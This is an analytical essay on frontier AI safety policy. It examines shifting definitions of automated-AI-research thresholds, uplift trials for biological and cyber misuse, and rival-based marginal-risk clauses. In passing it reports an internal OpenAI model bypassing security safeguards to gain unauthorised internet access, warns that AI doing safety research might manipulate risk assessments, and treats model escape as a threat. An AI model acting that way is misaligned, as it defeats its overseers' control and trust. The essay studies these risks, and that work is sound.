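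In this scenario, AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. The February wording required a pace of 20 points a year, so Anthropic's models would not have crossed the threshold. The April wording required 8, so they probably would have. The July wording requires 20 again, so they have not. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification, but it replaced a dated baseline with a hypothetical one, which changed the answer in this scenario.

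Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's help is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be a strong argument that the trend will continue at its current rate. I find this fairly persuasive with regard to speed, because governments and safety researchers have as much time to respond to progress of 10 points a year as they had before, whether people or AI do the work.

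One weakness, though, is that the slowdown that hides AI's contribution might end. In the example, a new supply of chips might bring the pace without AI back up from 4 to 10. If AI still multiplied that pace by two and a half, progress would jump to 25 points a year and cross the threshold, even though the models had not improved at research. Anthropic's wording covers a pace that it "expects" as well as one it observes, which helps if the company sees the change coming.

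The July wording excludes some cases of accelerating progress as well as constant progress. If the pace rose from 10 to 15, AI would be making progress almost four times as fast as people could manage alone, but the models would still fall short of the required 20. A threshold for the *beginning* of recursive self-improvement arguably ought to include this case. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

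Other dangers depend on how much of the research AI does, whatever the overall speed. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this threshold because AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and might manipulate it. The same risk would exist if the pace of research stayed constant. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI covers part of the problem, and the replacement route would apply to models that could do all of the researchers' work. But models that did 90% of it at a constant pace would not cross the research threshold by either route.

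Measurement is difficult under all three definitions. Nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate it. The fastest past pace is a historical fact, but Anthropic has to decide when AI's contribution became "significant", and a later cut-off could add faster years to the baseline and raise the threshold.

If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, it must have an outside expert review the full one. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to say with confidence that its models had not crossed its previous AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It then redefined the threshold twice in the next five months, which invites the suspicion that it was trying to avoid crossing it. However,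 the April version was easier to cross, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's 2024 baseline avoids the hypothetical because the pace of progress in 2024 is already set. If AI's help only offset a slowdown, OpenAI's test of pace would give the same answer as Anthropic's July version. But OpenAI would rate a superhuman research agent Critical even if the overall pace stayed the same, so it can catch a dangerous ability that the test of pace would miss. The baseline's weakness is that someone has to decide what progress in 2026 is "equivalent" to the step from o1 to o3, and tests that separated those two models are probably too easy to measure progress now.

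### On what evidence did OpenAI rate GPT-6.2 Astra High?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's determination, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that Astra, but not Sol, met the High threshold for self-improvement. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public, though this wording leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model reached it earlier. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging", but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if it mattered most.

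The determination does not mention 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High self-improvement from others that it calls informational, so tests of the models played a part. The different ratings for Astra and Sol also suggest this, since company-wide productivity figures could not easily distinguish two models released on the same day. But a test score alone can't show that a model would help a researcher in 2024 as much as an extra engineer. That requires an argument that a certain score corresponds to that much help, and the announcement of the rating doesn't include one. The announcement therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI used the 2024 comparison.

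OpenAI has also published figures on its own research, which are closer to what the threshold describes. In September, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported the company's estimate that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same week, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

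At face value, three days' work is more than one full-time assistant would do. Yet GPT-6 Astra, the public model at the time, was not rated High. Either the volume of work did not decide the rating, or unreleased models were doing much of the work.

One good reason not to rely on volume is that OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Suppose half of a project's time goes on coding and analysis, and half on waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the coding and analysis four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Whether that equals the impact of a good research engineer depends on what the engineer could have done about the waiting.

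The day after the release, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title. *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much staff use agents, how the cost compares with that of human labour, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, along with researchers' own views and an index of model capabilities. Data like these could make a comparison with 2024 easier than a comparison with 2021 is in biology, because a company can look up how much code its researchers wrote and how many experiments they ran two years ago.

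The records would still need interpreting, because a researcher who changes five times as much code as in 2024 may be producing five times as much value, or may be letting an agent write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. OpenAI could make its rating much easier to check by publishing the 2024 figures beside the current ones, along with its estimate of how much a mid-career engineer would have added to the 2024 figures.

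## What have uplift trials compared models with?

A baseline such as "the internet" stays vague until somebody has to use it. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model, split them at random into groups and set them all the same task. One group gets an AI model on top of the baseline tools. The control group gets only the baseline tools, so it is the counterfactual baseline made concrete. The result is

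uplift = average score with the model − average score of the control group

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being better with computers. With enough participants, a random split makes the groups alike in everything except their tools.

Researchers running an uplift trial have to choose which tools the control group can use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials and found that these tools varied widely. Some control groups had a basic search engine, while others could consult human experts or use other software.

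### What the trials found

Early trials found little uplift. In a study by the research organisation RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Experts rated the plans about equally viable (p = 0.64, so a gap at least as large would often arise by chance). RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

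In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and its control group also had the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was conclusive. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had too many limitations to settle the question. The warning was fair, since a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a real effect.

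By 2025, access to models was clearly improving people's written plans. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had basic internet resources, averaged 25% on a marking scheme applied by the consultancy Deloitte, compared with 42% for a group that also had Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for a group that also had Claude Opus 4. Every participant's plan still contained a critical failure, but the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger protections.

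Laboratory work has shown much less uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, run for the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

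In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059), and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For the main result, the ratio of the two groups' completion rates, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for work done on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Overall accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices and 22.2% for experts without it.

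The two results can be reconciled. A model can answer a written question largely by itself, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial the models alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, a novice has to recognise healthy cells and keep equipment sterile, and a chatbot can only describe how to do this. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the control group already had a strong alternative to AI for learning manual skills.

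The largest trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. The model gave what the researchers called material uplift only in the radiological scenario. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

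The comparisons are weaker in cybersecurity. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. They spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine, then another hour with the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Any improvement in the second hour could have come from the model, practice or having more time.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI system to try to meet the standards of a national competition. A case like this can show that something is possible, but not how much the AI added, because nobody knows how the student would have done without it.

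*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) has a much cleaner design. Its 162 subjects managed security settings in Microsoft's Entra software, half with suggestions from an AI agent and half without them. But the trial measures how much the agent helps defenders, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps attackers.

### How the control group changes the answer

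| Trial | Participants | What the control group had | What the AI group had as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, biology | 15 teams | Internet | A chatbot from 2023 |
| OpenAI, biology | 100 | Internet | GPT-4 |
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, hacking | 62 | Search engine, in the same people's first hour | Llama 3 405B, in their second hour |
| Anthropic, biology | 8–10 per group | Basic internet resources | Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 |
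| *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, cyber defence | 162 | Security software | An AI agent's suggestions |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 | Internet, with all known AI tools blocked | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology | 57 | Internet, with AI search answers off | Models from several companies |
| Gupta and colleagues, four types of weapon | 527 | Search engine | An unreleased model |

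None of these control groups was meant to have a modern chatbot. The trials therefore measure how much AI helps people who would otherwise have none, rather than how much a new model helps people who already use others. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic compares its models with the most easily accessible alternative, "in this case, the internet". That was a reasonable description of a novice's alternative in 2023, but for many novices today the most accessible alternative is another chatbot.

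Anthropic's own trial gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because the Sonnet 4 group can serve as a second control group for Opus 4. The table below adds two invented rows for controls that the trial didn't include.

| Control for Opus 4 (63%) | Control group's score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| Internet with AI search answers (invented) | 35% | 1.8 | 28 points |
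| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.5 | 21 points |
| Internet and an equally good rival model (invented) | 63% | 1.0 | 0 points |

The people using Opus 4 did equally well in every row. Only the comparison changed. (The 21-point gap may be a little too wide, since the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable than the released one.)

Active Site's trial and the Scale AI trial can't answer the question about rivals either, because their participants could switch between several companies' models. That is realistic, but the results measure the combined effect of all those models, so Google could not use them to work out how much risk Gemini alone adds.

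A control group without AI can also be stronger or weaker than a real novice. In one task, a virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, so the uplift disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because finding the paper was the hardest part of the task. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because some refusals by the models and a missing section of the instructions also affected the task.

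Active Site weakened its control group in one respect by blocking email and messaging and barring participants from posting questions in forums. It wanted to know what novices could do without human help, but a real novice without AI might ask somebody. If a chatbot's main benefit is to replace a knowledgeable friend, a trial that prevents participants from asking one will overstate that benefit.

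Amazon's trial has part of the same problem as Meta's. People who revised their plans with the model had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the second day's work rather than from the model. Gupta and colleagues largely protect their conclusion by also requiring uplift in the other comparison, between separate groups who wrote plans from scratch.

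They also used a baseline that involved no participants. To judge whether plans written with the model were reliable enough to be worrying, they compared experts' estimates of the plans' chance of success with the record of real plots. Of 387 chemical plots in a historical database, 11 had caused 100 or more casualties, so the researchers set the bar for chemical plans at 3%. The plans written with the model averaged 11%, well above the bar. For chemical weapons, though, the model had given no material uplift over a search engine, so plans written without it might well have cleared the bar too. Comparing a plan with historical plots can show that it looks dangerous, but a control group is needed to show whether the model is the reason.

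### Why "internet only" is hard to arrange

Participants in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug anywhere else. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns about such after-hours use. It also points out that search engines increasingly contain AI and that AI now generates some of the web pages they find. Researchers can switch off a search engine's AI features, but it's hard to see how they could filter out AI-generated pages.

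Active Site did the most to keep its control group from using AI. The researchers supplied participants' laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on those devices and on the network, and banned participants from studying the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, each in no more than a quarter of their sessions, or at most 1.3% of the group's sessions in total. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Others may have used AI without reporting it.

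Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their control group used Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI answers, and the researchers logged every use of a model on the study's own platform. They admit they could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere, but argue that most people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour and had little reason to cheat.

Even a little cheating in a small trial's control group can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that two of the eight people in Anthropic's control group had secretly used Claude and scored 63%, like the Opus 4 group. The other six must then have averaged about 12% for the whole group to average 25%. The true uplift would have been 51 percentage points instead of 38, or a ratio of 5.1 instead of 2.5.

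The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways to help exclude contaminated results, including separate schedules for the two groups and an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. But the more thoroughly researchers remove AI, the less the control group's internet resembles the one people actually use. The trial then gives a more accurate comparison with an internet without AI, which is an increasingly outdated baseline.

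### Ratios and percentage points

Researchers can report the same trial as a ratio or as a difference. For Opus 4, these are

ratio = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

difference = 63% − 25% = 38 percentage points

The choice matters most when the control group does badly, because dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. The following results come from Anthropic's trial, Zhang and colleagues' trial and Active Site's trial:

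| Task | Control group | AI group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plan (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| Virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 | 13.5 points |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

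The virology test has the highest ratio in the table, but AI raised scores on the coding task by almost three times as many points.

For estimating harm, the difference is usually more useful than the ratio. If 1,000 people attempt an attack and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5 and there are four more successful attacks. If the model raises it from 20% to 40%, the ratio is 2, but there are 200 more. The subtraction in the first section also gives a difference. However, none of the scores in the table is the probability of a successful attack. A plan that scores 63% on a marking scheme may have no chance of working if the missing 37% includes an essential step.

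Anthropic judged its trial mainly by the ratio of the assisted group's average score to the control group's. It considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. But the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached the upper limit. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible difference was 75. Opus 4 came in below the lower limit of 2.8, but the same plans would have put it above that limit if the control group had averaged 22%.

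Three points is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which spans the limit. Anthropic was therefore right to conclude that the result did not rule out a dangerous level of uplift.

Amazon's rule has the opposite weakness. Gupta and colleagues required an improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, so a model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 0.5% to 5% would not count, despite the tenfold increase. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average chance of 2.6%, so the improvement could not have reached ten points even if the control group had scored zero. This measure, the closest to actual harm, therefore could not have shown uplift, though others, such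 as the accuracy of each step, still could have.

Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is also easy to misread. They write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, or 18% accuracy. So accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level, a gain of about 12 or 13 percentage points.

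Time is a third measure of uplift. In Active Site's trial, people with AI managed to grow cells about six days sooner on average. A saving like this could matter a lot to an attacker who is likely to give up or get caught, but a comparison of final success rates would not show it.

### Did the tested models have safeguards?

Anthropic removed the safeguards for its 2025 trial, so the 38-point result applies to a novice who has already got past them. The trial compared pre-mitigation performance with a baseline without AI, a combination that tends to produce the largest uplift. Active Site's participants used models without safety filters, although the models may still have had their refusal training.

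RAND's teams used publicly available chatbots, which sometimes refused to help. This makes the lack of uplift hard to interpret, since refusals can look like inability. Finding no uplift with safeguards on can support a claim about the product with the safeguards it had at the time, but not about the model without them.

Zhang and colleagues also left the safeguards on and still found a large uplift. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. That figure includes people who never mentioned the subject, because the researchers drew it largely from free-text comments. Many of the questions also resemble ordinary coursework or research, and a company might well want its model to answer them. The trial shows that the safeguards of mid-2025 let novices get a lot of help with advanced biology, but it doesn't show how those safeguards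 would have performed against someone openly planning an attack.

Testing a model both with and without safeguards would be more informative. According to the survey of earlier trials by Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic did this in 2024, when it gave experts either the ordinary or the helpful-only version of Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. Amazon tested its model, found the radiological uplift, then trained the model against the specific problems and updated its filters. When Amazon retested the model under the same criteria, it no longer exceeded the limits. Of these trials, Amazon's comes closest to measuring risk before and after mitigation on the same scale.

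### Small samples, safe tasks and old models

Most trials are too small to detect modest effects. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants, and some had fewer than 20. In 2024, Anthropic found no uplift in a laboratory pilot with eight people, in which everyone did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten participants. The AI group tended to do better, but the pilot was too small to show whether AI was the reason.

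Active Site expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, a gap that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. But the tasks proved so hard that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Researchers would need about 70% more participants to meet it with the same chance of detecting an effect.

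The tasks are also safer and simpler than a real attack. Active Site's novices produced a harmless virus in a laboratory already equipped for them, and they never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. These omissions could bias the result in either direction. AI might help more with the planning and purchasing that the trial left out, or an attacker might fail at those stages with or without it. In the trials based on written plans, experts judge whether a plan would work, and nobody can ethically test those judgments.

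The models tested in uplift trials are usually out of date by the time the results appear. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its paper came out in February 2026. Repeating a trial on a new model means recruiting a new group of people, while repeating a multiple-choice test can take an afternoon. Few companies run even one trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

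Models can change while researchers are preparing or running a trial. GPT-5 came out during Active Site's trial, and the researchers let the novices use it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was preparing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The 2026 guidelines recommend using the same model version throughout the study, which makes the result easier to interpret but means it describes an older model.

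People's skill at using AI also changes. Participants in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image to the model. A company that releases a model wants to know what people will be able to do with it over the following years, as they learn, but a trial can measure only what they can do now. The gap in performance between Zhang and colleagues' novices and the models working alone suggests that people still have a good deal to learn.

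## May a developer subtract the risk rivals already pose?

None of these trials gave the control group a rival's chatbot, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and some other developers allow themselves to consider rivals' models when deciding how well to protect their own. They reason that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, protecting one more model achieves little. Each developer may be right about its own model, but protecting all of their models could still achieve more than a little, so the exact terms of each company's policy matter.

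### OpenAI's three conditions

The marginal risk clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
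- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause does cover Critical models, but it lets OpenAI change how much protection it requires, and a rival's release is not enough to allow that change if the rival's safeguards are as good as OpenAI's.

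OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a second way, which does not require the three conditions to be met. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not specify whether a high baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient. If a high baseline makes the group more lenient, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the marginal risk clause.

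In its legal compliance framework, OpenAI promises to deploy only models with acceptable residual risk, and this promise may restrict both routes. OpenAI judges residual risk by the scale and probability of harm and by the safeguards in place, and the passage on accepting risk does not mention rivals. Such a limit would apply however careless other companies were, although the passage gives no numerical threshold for "acceptable".

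### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic has had an escape clause since its first policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, reports that the clause at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic do so if any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then also press the US government to regulate.

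Apart from that clause, the old policy, version 2.2, was strict. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards or an adequate substitute in place, it would replace the model with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

Even so, rivals could affect how Anthropic judged its safeguards. One test was whether attackers could get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Read literally, that phrase includes rivals' chatbots, so the test would have become easier for Anthropic to pass as other companies released better models.

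Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic changed its starting point in February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security good enough to stop states from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had.

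The starting point matters most when nobody knows how careful the rivals are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In such cases, the new policy leaves the weaker requirements in force, whereas the old policy kept the stronger ones.

### What Anthropic must do when it cites rivals

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if those models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

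If the developer judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve it and then inform the board and the trust. The extra approval is a real check, but the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in whether the role of marginal risk counts as "major".

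Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
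| It has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

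The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, however dangerous its own model is. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

The first two rows may soon matter. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. So it is unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model yet. The first row also covers models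 that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, but the row applies only if no competitor is close behind.

### Was the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not make a model safe enough. It could keep its promise and pause, which it believed would leave it behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because it is more honest.

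The argument for honesty is good, but Anthropic still has an incentive to conclude that its models add little risk. It now also has a reason to describe that conclusion as a minor part of its case, because making it a major part requires approval from the board and the trust.

Dropping the promise also removed a signal. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would get less attention. They worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

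### Similar clauses elsewhere

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This caveat was broader than OpenAI's clause, because Google DeepMind did not promise to announce a change or to remain more protective than its rivals.

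Meta's old "uniquely enable" condition had a similar effect, since an equally capable rival model could keep Meta's model below the critical threshold. The risk assessment in Microsoft's 2025 framework covered how much a model adds to the tools already available, specifically including models that anyone can download.

### Why developers want to subtract

Anthropic bases its case on the total risk to society, which depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

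In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the more ambitious claim that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He argues that other companies copy its safety methods, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

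This claim relies on a counterfactual baseline, a world without Anthropic, and nobody can observe what rivals would have done in it. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence induces others to race too. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set a good example from second place.

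Their disagreement exposes a gap in marginal risk analysis. Subtracting rivals' risk treats it as fixed, but rivals may respond to a release:

full effect of a release = risk the model adds directly + change in risk from rivals' response

Suppose a model adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a rival then rushes out its own model with unfinished safeguards, which adds another 0.03. The first release has raised the risk by 0.04 points, but a marginal analysis would include only 0.01. When the rival writes its own report, it may count the first company's model as part of the baseline. Rivals could instead lower the risk, as Amodei hopes, by copying the first company's safeguards. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but "unavoidably" is accurate only for risks that Anthropic's own conduct doesn't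 affect.

Recent events suggest that leading developers can exercise some restraint despite competition. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, though no incident had prompted it. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. These delays are evidence against the idea that a company must always match its least careful rival, though a few months' delay doesn't show that either company could hold back for years while others caught up.

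### Five developers with the same excuse

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.01% if all five models are protected and 0.10% if one is unprotected. Additional unprotected models don't raise the risk further.

If all five models are unprotected, each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. If it withdrew the model or protected it perfectly, attackers would use one of the other four and the risk would stay at 0.10%. The five reported risks add up to zero, but removing all five models would cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points. Anthropic's promise to admit high absolute risk is useful here because readers couldn't learn about those 0.09 points from the five marginal risk reports.

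The order in which companies act also matters. The first company to drop its safeguards raises the risk by the full 0.09 points, and the other four can then drop theirs without raising it further. Reversing the increase is harder because the risk doesn't fall until all five companies have restored their safeguards, when it drops by the full 0.09 points.

Promises that depend on rivals can help with this, but only if the companies are already well protected. If all five companies had made Anthropic's second commitment and were well protected, each would be bound to keep its safeguards. But the commitment would bind none of them if all five were unprotected, because each would be waiting for the others. They would then need a law or an agreement to add safeguards at the same time.

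The example assumes that one unprotected model is as bad as five. For some dangers, each model adds a risk of its own:

| Unprotected models | Yearly risk if one is enough | Yearly risk if each adds its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.028% |
| 2 | 0.100% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.064% |
| 4 | 0.100% | 0.082% |
| 5 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The middle column fits a terrorist who can choose between chatbots. The right-hand column fits a model that might escape its developer's control, since the chance of that doesn't fall just because another company's model might escape too. In that column, a company that protects its model cuts the risk by 0.018 points whatever the others do, so rivals' carelessness is no reason to protect it less. Yet OpenAI's clause applies to all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where loss of control is one of the main concerns.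 Anthropic doesn't limit its marginal risk analysis to misuse either.

### Do OpenAI's conditions stop the slide?

If one unprotected model is enough, OpenAI's first condition would stop it from being the first company to drop its safeguards, because that would raise the risk from 0.01% to 0.10%. Once another company had dropped its safeguards, the condition would no longer restrain OpenAI, because OpenAI could not raise the risk any further.

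The third condition, staying more protective than the rival, would then be very easy to meet. If the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99% of attempts to stopping 1% and still be more protective.

Partial safeguards are a better test. Suppose that each attacker tries each of the five models once, that the safeguards fail independently, and that getting through any one of them is enough. The yearly risk is then

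0.01% + 0.09% × (1 − the product of the five shares stopped)

| Careless rival stops | The other four stop | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% each | 0.014% |
| 50% | 99% each | 0.057% |
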